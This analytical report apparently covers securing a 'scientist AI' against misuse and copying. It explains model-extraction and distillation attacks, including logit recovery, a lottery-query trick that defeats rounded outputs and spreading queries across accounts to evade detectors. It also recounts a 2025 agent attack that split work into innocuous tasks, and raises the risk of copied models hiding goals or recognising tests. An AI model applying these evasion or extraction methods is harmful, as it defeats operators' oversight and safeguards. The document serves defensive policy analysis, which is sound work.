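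Sometimes no analysis of the questions can separate misuse from research. A team developing a treatment and a group planning harm may need the same facts in the same order. Khilar gives a simple limit for this case. Let π be the chance that an honest group whose questions follow the same pattern as a malicious group's appears in a given week, and α′ the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. Then

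chance of catching the malicious group ≤ α′ ÷ π

If such an honest group appears in 20% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the operator can catch the malicious group at most 5% of the time. In Khilar's tests, customers who were only evaluating a model from several accounts often set off the alarm as reliably as people copying the model.

Evidence from outside the log might remove this limit, though more computing power would not. The operator could repeat its vetting checks on the team, or find out whether a planned experiment took place. If c included these verified facts, the guardrail could treat two identical histories differently, but a malicious member of a real treatment team would still get through.

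### Cost and evidence

Monitoring that cannot stop misuse can still make it slower and less rewarding. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector got at most 42% of the benefit of a detectable one, because disguise used up questions that could have been useful. That figure comes from training one small model on mathematics, and disguise could sacrifice much less of the benefit for someone who needs only a few facts. Khilar also shows that an imperfect disguise delays detection instead of preventing it, since each week adds a little evidence.

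A scientist AI's operator can also delay answers. Few scientific questions need an answer within seconds, so the scaffold could hold the riskiest answers for a day while a slower monitor or a person reads the project's history. Urgent work, such as responding to an outbreak, would need a faster route with more staff.

Query logs are also useful after the event. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and hid the operation by dividing it into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. An investigator could do the same with a scientist AI's logs, if the operator had not already deleted the early questions to protect users' privacy. The logs would show which answers the group had received, so the operator could tighten the guardrail on that subject and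 warn the people best placed to prepare.

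## Copying a model through its answers

A group that spreads its questions over many accounts may be collecting answers to build its own model, rather than looking for a dangerous answer. Researchers call this model extraction, and it does not require breaking into the developer's servers.

The strictest form of extraction recovers the model's weights. Recovering all of them would give a copier the same thing as stealing the file. Most copiers settle for similar behaviour from a model with different weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals, accuracy and fidelity. A copy is accurate if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and it has fidelity if it gives the same answers to everything, including the mistakes. A company that wants a cheap substitute needs accuracy, while someone who wants to practise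 getting past a guardrail needs fidelity because they are looking for the guardrail's mistakes.

Distillation is the usual way to copy the behaviour of a large model. The copier trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model until the student has similar abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and LawZero might do so to make narrow guardrails. The disputes are about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

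### Why a probability reveals more than a verdict

A very small model shows why exact probabilities help a copier. Suppose a logistic model predicts whether an experiment will succeed from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β, and treats the result as the log-odds of success:

logit(p) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β

The copier doesn't know w₁, w₂ or β, but can choose the inputs and see p. Three questions are enough.

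| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Answer | Log-odds | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 26.9% | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | w₂ = 0.5 |

The copier can now work out every other answer without querying the model, such as 81.8% for the inputs (1, 1). In general, each exact probability gives one linear equation, and a model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 answers are enough to recover them all. The questions must be independent, since repeating one gives no new equation.

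If the model only answered yes or no, depending on whether p was above 50%, the same questions would return no, yes and no. Weights of 5 and −3 would also fit those answers. The copier would have to change an input little by little to find where the answer flips, and locating one of these points to within a thousandth takes about ten questions. Even then, doubling w₁, w₂ and β would leave every answer the same, so the probabilities can never be worked out from yes-or-no answers alone.

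Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on models of this kind in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They needed 41 questions on average when the model gave exact probabilities, and about 2,050 with the standard method when it gave only verdicts. However, a method that retrained its copy after each round of questions matched the original on over 99% of inputs after 827 questions, using verdicts alone. They also copied models that they had trained on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services.

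A hosted guardrail that returns only "allow" or "block" would be harder to copy than a Predictor that returns probabilities, but it could still be copied. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a copied spam filter can help a spammer avoid the real one. An attacker could likewise collect a guardrail's verdicts, train an imitation, and use it to search privately for harmful actions that the original might allow.

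### Explanations reveal more still

Some explanations of a model's answer list how much the answer would change if each input changed slightly. This list is called a gradient. For a simple linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model except the constant. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied networks with one hidden layer of h units. They proved that, under some conditions on the weights, the number of explanations needed to copy the network grows only slightly faster than h, however many inputs it has.

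*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, reports that copying a small network that recognises handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 plain labels. The survey also reports that another kind of explanation, which gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the answer, let copiers recover some decision trees exactly with far fewer questions.

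A scientist AI would explain its answers with statements in ordinary language, such as "the drug reaches the small airways", and give a probability for each. These statements would be very useful for training a student model, although they don't give equations for the original model's weights. A student trained on the reasons as well as the final answer, such as "59%", can learn to reproduce the steps and apply them to new questions, whereas training on the answer alone would leave it to infer the reasons.

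### How far these attacks reach

The most successful attack on a commercial language model recovered one layer, the large matrix used to score possible next tokens. Before choosing a token, the model multiplies a short list of internal numbers by this matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the short list has 1,024 numbers, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 basic lists. After slightly more than 1,024 varied questions, each new list of scores is therefore a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can use this to work out the length of the short list, and can recover the matrix from the same data, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

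Carlini and colleagues used this method on two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and recovered the whole matrix of each for under $20. The interface returned only the highest few scores, but users could add a bonus to any token to push it into that group. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the list, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

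The rest of a large model is much better protected. Carlini and colleagues explain that the methods for recovering whole networks fail on commercial language models, which are far larger, contain parts the methods can't handle, take words instead of adjustable numbers as input, and give answers of limited precision. Recovering a big Predictor one equation at a time would be impractical. If it had 100 billion weights, a copier would need at least 100 billion answers. Collecting them would take about 270 years, even if all 10,000 scientists in the earlier example were accomplices and each asked 100 questions a day. The copier would then still have to solve a system of nonlinear equations.

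The attack on the last layer would not transfer directly either, because a Predictor returns one number per statement rather than a score for each of thousands of tokens. Tramèr and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that models which average over many components would be harder to copy closely, and a scientist AI averages over sets of proposed statements. Its operator has little reason to fear that users will reconstruct the weights. Distillation is a much more realistic threat, because a student model can learn useful abilities from a tiny fraction of the teacher's possible answers.

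### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI warned US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to replicate leading American models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three firms of copying its Claude models and gave figures for them. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

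| Firm accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three firms together |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June 2026) | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the firms allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the firms from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

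The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies name StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four firms that Anthropic had accused. They allege that the six took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by the end of 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also say that distillation is the core of these firms' strategy, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

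China rejects these accusations. Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026) reports that its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" after earlier accusations about Kimi K3. The ministry called the September claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press (2026). It describes distillation as "a normal technical and commercial issue" in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter.

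CSET's introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its translation of the ministry's July statement, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models. The ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible, since a firm can distil its own models or open ones. But the prevalence of distillation is no defence against the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

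### How much the copiers gained

Some of these firms probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale. It is far less clear how much this improved their models. The three agencies say the firms saved a lot of time and money, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the copied data. But neither the agencies nor Anthropic compares a model trained on that data with one trained without it.

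The size of a campaign is a poor guide to its value. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges returned 2,000 tokens, it collected 300 million tokens, but developers train large models on trillions. Even so, a small set of worked solutions can improve a model a lot late in training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the scores could serve as rewards in training another model. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that it found the answers useful.

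Parts of the warning are also hard to interpret. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic used its report to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would also hold back its competitors.

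Even a moderate gain from distillation would matter for a scientist AI, because it could shorten the delay gained by withholding the model. A rival that needed eight months to build a comparable model might need four if it could train on the original's answers. Political pressure seems unlikely to prevent this. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much, and Anthropic dates most of Alibaba's campaign to the weeks after that article appeared.

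### What rounding does to a small probability

An obvious defence is to make the model's answers less precise. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on one common kind of model. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from answers that left out the probabilities.

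Rounding probabilities to two decimal places would be far too coarse for a scientist AI. Suppose a company checks its AI agents' actions by asking a hosted Predictor for the probability of a chemical accident with and without each action, and applies its own threshold α of 0.1. One action would raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 40 in 10,000.

| | Exact | Two decimal places | Nearest 0.5 in log-odds |
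|---|---|---|---|
| Without the action | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.00012 |
| With the action | 0.0040 | 0.00 | 0.0041 |
| Increase in log-odds | 3.7 | Undefined | 3.5 |

If probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, the company can't tell a routine action from one that makes an accident forty times as likely, since both risks appear as zero. A reported probability of zero also misleads anyone who combines it with other evidence, because under the rules of probability no later evidence can raise it.

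Rounding the log-odds instead avoids most of this damage. For probabilities between one in a million and 999,999 in a million, rounding the log-odds to the nearest 0.5 allows 57 different answers, compared with 101 when probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, so each answer reveals slightly less. But this rounding hides or exaggerates small changes. A true increase of 0.1 in log-odds might come out as 0 or 0.5, so the company could no longer apply its threshold reliably. It would be better for the operator's scaffold to apply α to the exact probabilities and return only the decision.

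A patient copier could recover some of the precision lost to rounding. A Predictor should be able to give the probability that both a drug works and an unrelated lottery with known odds comes up. By varying the odds until the rounded answer moves to the next step, the copier can work out the drug's probability more precisely, and ten extra questions narrow it down about a thousandfold. A similar trick, using bonuses, exposed hidden scores in OpenAI's interface.

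Rounding would do even less against distillation. The campaigns against Claude targeted written reasoning, coding and tool use, none of which depends on exact probabilities. A student model can learn a lot of chemistry from answers rounded to the nearest ten per cent. Rounding every answer would therefore hurt scientists more than copiers. An operator could give coarse log-odds only to unverified accounts, where the lost precision does little harm, and give vetted researchers full precision.

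### Hidden reasons and false answers

Developers of language models can hide a model's step-by-step reasoning and show only the conclusion. This withholds much of the best training material from anyone training a student model to copy it, but not all of it. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

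Hiding the reasons would reduce a scientist AI's usefulness much more than a chatbot's. A chemist who sees only that a catalyst has a 30% chance of working can't tell whether the doubt comes from its stability or its price, or design an experiment to find out. The chemist could still ask about stability and price separately, but so could someone trying to copy the model. The operator would therefore mainly be hiding the Explainer's ability to select which statements to consider. That ability is worth protecting, but it is also what a scientist who is stuck most needs from the system.

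The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. This would be a bad policy for a scientist AI. If the operator wrongly suspected 1% of 10,000 scientists, a hundred of them would unknowingly receive false probabilities, and some would plan experiments or treatments around those numbers. Other users would also trust the AI less, because none could be sure they weren't under suspicion. The agencies say that copiers have sophisticated ways to detect such countermeasures, which honest scientists would lack. It would be much safer to refuse openly, since the scaffold can already return "no prediction", or to suspend the account.

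A developer can watermark its model's outputs by giving them a faint statistical pattern, for instance by slightly favouring certain words over their equivalents, and later check whether a suspected copy shows the same pattern. In a scientist AI the pattern should go into the wording of the explanations, because putting it into the probabilities would make them slightly wrong. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it could help the developer prove a case against a company that sells its copy, provided that the company had not reworded all the outputs before training on them. It would be of little use against someone who runs the copy in private.

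### Limits and detection

Usage limits on each account would hardly have slowed the largest copying campaign. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out to an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A scientist who asks 100 questions a day would look far more suspicious than one of those accounts.

Limits work much better when accounts are hard to get. Suppose a copier gets 50 accounts through vetting, and each can ask 100 questions a day. Collecting 28.8 million answers would take almost 16 years, but collecting 150,000, the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, would take only 30 days. Vetting would therefore block a broad copy more reliably than a narrow one. For example, a copier that wanted only the Predictor's knowledge of battery materials might succeed within a single research project.

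To detect copying, Anthropic looks for huge numbers of requests concentrated in a few areas, with very repetitive structures. A good deal of ordinary science produces the same pattern. A chemist searching for a drug may ask, in the same words each time, whether each of 50,000 compounds binds to the same receptor. An operator could tell such work from copying more easily if the laboratory declared the search beforehand, with a list of compounds and a matching quota. Requests that jumped from receptors to batteries to crop genetics would then stand out.

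Some copying leaves no trace in the logs. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) notes that copiers can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than a direct attack. A thousand honest scientists who each sold a year of saved answers could supply millions of examples. The operator can forbid such sales in its terms of use, but it will seldom discover them. It also cannot sensibly forbid scientists from sharing answers with colleagues.

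### Whether the safety case transfers to a copy

The theorem by Bengio and colleagues applies only to Predictors trained by their method. A student trained to copy a Predictor's answers comes from a different process, so the theorem doesn't show that the student is about as safe as the original, even if the two give nearly the same answers.

There is a serious argument that some of the safety would survive anyway. If the copier trains a new network from scratch on a fixed file of questions and probabilities, and scores it only on how closely it matches those probabilities, nothing in the training rewards the network for the effects of its answers. The training might even satisfy the consequence-invariance requirement, and the network would have no obvious reason to develop goals.

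Other conditions would still fail. The student is trained to match the teacher's released answers rather than the ideal posterior P, so it learns the teacher's errors and adds its own. Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the training data with hostile intent, and here the copier chose every question. The training data also lacks the most dangerous answers, because the guardrail withheld them. This makes the student less useful to a poisoner than stolen weights would be. But if its new owner ran it behind a guardrail, its harm estimates would be worst in the subjects where they matter most, much as they would be for a Predictor trained on filtered data.

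Few copiers would start from scratch, because it is much cheaper to train an existing language model further on the collected answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that language models may pick up human drives by imitating human writing, and that rewarding them for pleasing evaluators makes this worse. Further training could teach such a model to answer like a scientist AI while leaving those drives in place, so people would believe it had no goals when it did.

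Comparing answers would not show whether the copy is as safe as the original. If the two agreed on 99.9% of 10 million test questions, the 10,000 disagreements might be random slips spread over every subject, or they might all concern whether people should switch the copy off, and the score would be the same. The argument against the second possibility, that nothing in training would have favoured so many coordinated errors, has been made only for the original. Testers could examine the disagreements for a pattern, but a model with goals might recognise a test and answer it honestly.

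The danger is greater if the copier uses the Predictor to give rewards, as DeepSeek allegedly used Claude. Somebody could train an agent to propose plans and reward it whenever the Predictor gave a plan a high chance of success. Although the rewards would come from an honest model, the agent would learn to pursue outcomes, which LawZero's training rules are meant to prevent. It would also learn to find plans that the Predictor overrates. An operator could make this harder by limiting how many plans one project may submit for scoring, but that could also hinder honest engineers, who use such scores to improve their designs.

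The student also lacks the original's guardrail. It might learn to return "no prediction" in cases like those where the original does, but the copier can leave those cases out of the training data. Anthropic similarly expects models distilled without permission to lose their safeguards, and warns that the risk multiplies if the copier publishes the weights.

A model trained on a scientist AI's answers may turn out more truthful than one trained on an ordinary chatbot's, since an honest teacher is probably better than a deceptive one. But that falls well short of a safety case. A company that offers a copy as a safe scientist AI should have to show what model it started from, what data it used and what its training rewarded, because a match between the copy's answers and the original's can't establish any of these.

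## Publishing discovered theories while withholding the model

A developer worried about copying could publish its scientist AI's discoveries without letting outsiders query the system. It would then have to decide how much of each discovery to publish. In the earlier example of the lung drug, "the drug halves flare-ups" is a result. A theory explains the result, perhaps by describing how the drug reaches the small airways and blocks the receptor that starts the inflammation. The means of producing more theories are the trained networks, the scaffold and practical knowledge, such as which prompts led to the discovery.

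The case for publishing only results and theories is that the public gains the knowledge while the developer keeps control of the general capability. Doctors can use a theory of lung disease, and a poisoner can't learn about nerve agents from it, whereas anyone with a copy of the Predictor could ask it about both. Reviewers can spend weeks on each theory, which would be impossible with a million answers a day. With no outside users, there are no customer accounts to steal, and nobody can disguise a dangerous question by splitting it into fifty that look harmless.

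The policy would also work under the strictest security. The draft level 5 standard rules out an online service, but staff could check a finished paper and carry it out of the building. Papers would give someone trying to copy the model fairly little to train on. A thousand papers of 20,000 tokens each contain 20 million tokens, a fifteenth of the 300 million that DeepSeek may have collected from Claude.

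### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

AI companies already publish discoveries made by models they have not released. One example is Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT must take time that grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. The paper refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anyone can download the paper and its source files and reuse them under an open licence. Anthropic disclosed that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, but it has not released the model.

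Eleven days before that release, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) solved an old puzzle about the source of the "seed" numbers that generate the curves in a widely used digital signature standard. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people feared it had picked them to hide a weakness. The seeds were the output of an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes rewriting the method as a short program. The program produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the standard contains, and nobody has explained the difference.

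This release made people safer without giving attackers anything useful. One suspected way of planting a weakness required choosing from about 2^70 possible seeds, or 70 bits of freedom. Valsorda calculates that, even on generous assumptions, the clock would have left the NSA with barely 30 bits.

Other releases disclosed more about how the model worked, or much less.

| Discovery in 2026 | Result and theory | Means of producing more |
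|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and a weakened version of the cipher AES, July | Full papers, with working code for HAWK | Prompts and some of the model's reasoning published, access to the model restricted |
| Riemann zeta function, August | Paper, formal proof and a shorter explanation | Transcripts published, model withheld |
| Curve seeds, October | The generator and its starting times | Model withheld |
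| 3-SAT, October | Paper, source files and formal proof | Model withheld |
| Lattice cryptography, November | The most important papers and proofs | Model withheld |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December | That they exist, and which standards they do not affect | Methods and models withheld |

The July release shows that the means of discovery include more than the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model at first would not try to improve on known attacks against AES because it considered the task impossible. Over three days, a researcher sent three short prompts telling it to keep to its target and look for something hard. A rival with a similar model could quickly copy that approach. Anthropic disclosed more about its August result on the zeta function, releasing detailed transcripts of the model's process. A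 developer that wants to keep its means of discovery private would have to withhold such transcripts, although other scientists would learn a lot from them.

### Whether a theory is safer than a model

A theory covers a narrower subject than a model, but it is much harder to control. If transfers are limited to 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs about 12 days to copy a terabyte of weights but only a tenth of a second to copy a 100-kilobyte paper. The thief could also remember the main idea. People can use the theory without special chips, and nobody can withdraw it after it has been read.

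Other developers will also train their models on a published theory. If the theory is hazardous, people who could not have understood the original paper may then be able to learn it from open models, which weakens the protection that the subject's difficulty provides. Publication also partly undoes efforts to filter hazardous documents out of training data.

A scientist AI that works as intended could make these problems worse, because its designers want short causal theories that people can follow. A doctor might use a statistical pattern to predict which patients will get worse. With a causal theory, the doctor could also work out what to change to make them better, but the same theory could be used to work out what would make them worse. Long, obscure theories would be safer to publish but much less useful to science.

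Publishing a theory also releases every conclusion that follows from it, including those its publisher has not noticed. The page for the 3-SAT paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI had published its own refutation of the hypothesis at about the same time, and by the end of November people had used it to build new attacks on a family of encryption methods. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes these attacks in a footnote as only slightly faster than exponential. The statement does not suggest that the attacks threaten anyone yet, but they show how quickly people can apply a theory from one subject to another.

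Theories about AI itself are a special case, because a better way to train a Predictor can be used to produce more theories. A developer that published everything its system discovered about machine learning could give away its capability even if the weights never leaked. It should review such discoveries as strictly as it would a request for the weights.

A developer could use the guardrail to check a theory before publishing it, but would have no verified reader to put in the context c. In the earlier virus example, telling one vetted laboratory about a mutation added 0.05 to the log-odds, and telling an unknown user added 0.26. If publishing the same fact tripled the chance of an attack, it would add 1.1, far above an α of 0.1. The Predictor would also have to predict what readers might work out over many years, so people should also review the riskier theories.

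### Information hazards

In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, a Predictor's honesty gives no protection against information hazards.

Bostrom's typology distinguishes the hazard in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from the hazard in a general idea. His example of an idea hazard is that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, which was dangerous to spread even without a blueprint. A developer's first instinct may be to publish the theory and remove the data, but this achieves very little if experts who have the idea could easily work out the data themselves. It works if the data are hard to produce.

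He also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact, even one that is already public. Suppose a criminal group could spend $1 million searching for a flaw in a cipher and would earn $10 million if it found one. If the group puts its chance of success at 5%, the expected return is $500,000, so it does not search. Then a company announces that it has found a flaw but gives no details. If this raises the group's estimate to 50%, the expected return rises to $5 million and the search becomes worthwhile.

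Something like this may have happened in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods, but they said the weaknesses were mathematical and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. According to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, one of the curves in the October puzzle, within a day of the government's own warning on 2 December. These details give attackers a good idea of where to look, though they don't prove where the weaknesses are.

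The companies still had a strong reason to announce the weaknesses, because people won't know to replace weak encryption unless someone tells them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they brought forward the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

### Five options and their costs

A developer with a hazardous theory has more choices than publishing it or hiding it.

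| Option | When it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Defenders can act faster than attackers | Nobody can take it back |
| Delay until defences exist | A repair is possible and somebody is working on it | People stay exposed meanwhile, and the theory may leak |
| Partial publication | The missing part is hard to reconstruct | Honest readers cannot fully use or check the work |
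| Restricted circulation | A small, known group needs the details | Outsiders are excluded, and every recipient might leak |
| Silence | The theory enables a new harm and has few good uses | Nobody prepares, and the benefits are lost |

Withholding a discovery is much harder to justify when the danger already exists. Users of a flawed cipher remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. But if a theory would make possible a weapon that nobody has yet thought of, withholding it leaves people about as safe as before, at least until someone else thinks of it.

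Anthropic briefly delayed publishing an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38. Anthropic told the designers in June and published in July. No products used HAWK, so nothing had to be repaired first, and full publication helped the standards agency judge the candidate. In the July post, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects. By early December, the company had found weaknesses serious enough to withhold.

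The lattice results of November show how restricted circulation can go wrong. Anthropic sent its drafts to several cryptographers on 16 November and published on the 30th. The main result was a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. At the key sizes people use, it was far slower than the attacks already known. The two weeks gave the reviewers time to establish this, but before they could say so, rumours spread that AI had broken encryption. Mowshowitz recounts that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted a hash of its title. Somebody worked out the title by the next morning. A plain hash gives a short title little protection, because people can hash likely titles until one matches.

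Knodel (2026) observes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even the existence of the review group added to the alarm. She argues that journalists and others should have waited for the disclosure. That is sensible, but a developer can't count on people to wait, so it should have a short public statement ready in case a draft leaks.

Biosecurity offers an example of longer-lasting limits on circulation. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign known toxins and viral proteins, in a *Science* study that NTI cites as an example of managed access. Screening software at companies that make DNA to order missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's developers to fix it. The updated software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

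The published paper describes the problem and the repair, so governments and DNA companies know what to do. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS holds the sensitive data and code in tiers. Researchers who want access say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts at IBBIS decides on each request, and those approved sign an agreement on how they will use the material. Neither Microsoft, which led the study, nor the journal decides on requests. As a model for publishing dangerous findings, this has an advantage over the October releases, because Anthropic alone chose what to include in those.

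Managed access suits data and code better than it suits a theory. A committee can give a laboratory one file and require the laboratory to delete it after a project, but the committee cannot make scientists forget an idea. If the idea is the hazard, the committee would have to give access to far fewer people, and the scientists it refused might still work the idea out from what those with access published.

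Another option is to publish failed attacks. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Defenders could use this list to choose stronger systems without learning how to break the weak ones. Attackers would also learn which systems aren't worth their time, but this seems a small drawback.

### How long a secret lasts

Any delay ends when somebody else makes the same discovery. Let r be the rate at which each of k other groups might find a theory in a given month, and D the number of months the developer plans to wait. If the groups work independently and the rate is constant, the average time before someone else finds the theory or the developer publishes it is

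(1 − e^(−krD)) ÷ kr

If the developer plans a 12-month delay and each rival group finds the same theory at a rate of 5% a month, the developer has about nine months on average with one rival group and about four and a half with four. The true figure may be lower, because groups that use similar models and read the same papers tend to have the same ideas.

Events in 2026 suggest that rediscovery can be very fast. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time, so either company would have gained almost nothing by withholding its proof. Both also found weaknesses in current cryptography, but they have not said whether these were the same. They add in their statement that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

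Rediscovery may also be cheap. At RAND's 2024 figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the 14 million tokens for the 3-SAT algorithm would cost under $70. A research model in 2026 may cost far more to run, and the token count may leave out failed attempts. But a developer should not assume that a theory is safe from rediscovery just because its own system needed great effort to find it.

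Rediscovery is most dangerous when it is kept secret, because a developer waiting for a repair would see no sign that a hostile government had already found the same flaw. The developer should therefore base the publication delay on how fast defenders can work, and plan to publish a warning early if they fall behind.

### Who should decide

The developer knows the most about the discovery but has a stake in whether to publish it, since publishing brings fame and withholding may bring money. It may also lack the expertise to judge the hazard. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were not experts in cryptography, and two of them needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

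Governments can warn the owners of important systems and may know what attackers are planning, but they also have their own interests. The NSA protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so a flaw in a cipher can be both a danger and an opportunity for it. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, although people worldwide use the same cryptography. According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

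Government involvement did not produce a clear message either. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

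Independent experts are the obvious alternative. CIRG has 21 members, most of them at universities in North America and Europe, and offers advice on how to disclose a break. It formed during the rumours (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*), so it had little time to prepare. It can only advise, and it sees only what companies choose to show it.

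LawZero could set up a standing panel before it has any theories to withhold. The panel would need scientists in the relevant field, people who run the systems at risk, and members from several countries. LawZero could present its case to the panel but would not have a vote. Each decision to withhold a theory should expire after a fixed time, perhaps six months, unless the panel renews it and gives reasons. Otherwise, secrecy tends to continue because nobody has to justify it.

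### What a developer gains from unpublished theories

A developer that holds theories nobody else has can profit by making products, trading on what it knows or using one theory to find the next. Some of this is ordinary business. But a company that patents a drug has to publish how to make and use it in return for a temporary monopoly, while a developer that keeps its theories secret gets an advantage without publishing them.

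The cryptography case shows how much private knowledge can be worth. The Rupture Brief describes knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails as becoming "the private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% on the day of the joint statement and then fell back, as traders guessed whether the weaknesses affected it. Someone who already knew the answer could have traded on it. That opportunity existed for months, though there is no evidence that anyone at the companies took it.

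The larger worry for a scientist AI is that these advantages build on one another. A developer could add its unpublished theories to the context of later queries, or train the next Predictor on them, while outside scientists worked from older knowledge. After a few years, those scientists might no longer understand the papers the developer did publish. Withholding the model to protect the public would then have given one organisation a lead in many sciences. LawZero is a nonprofit, which reduces the temptation to sell its discoveries, but its government funders might want to see them first.

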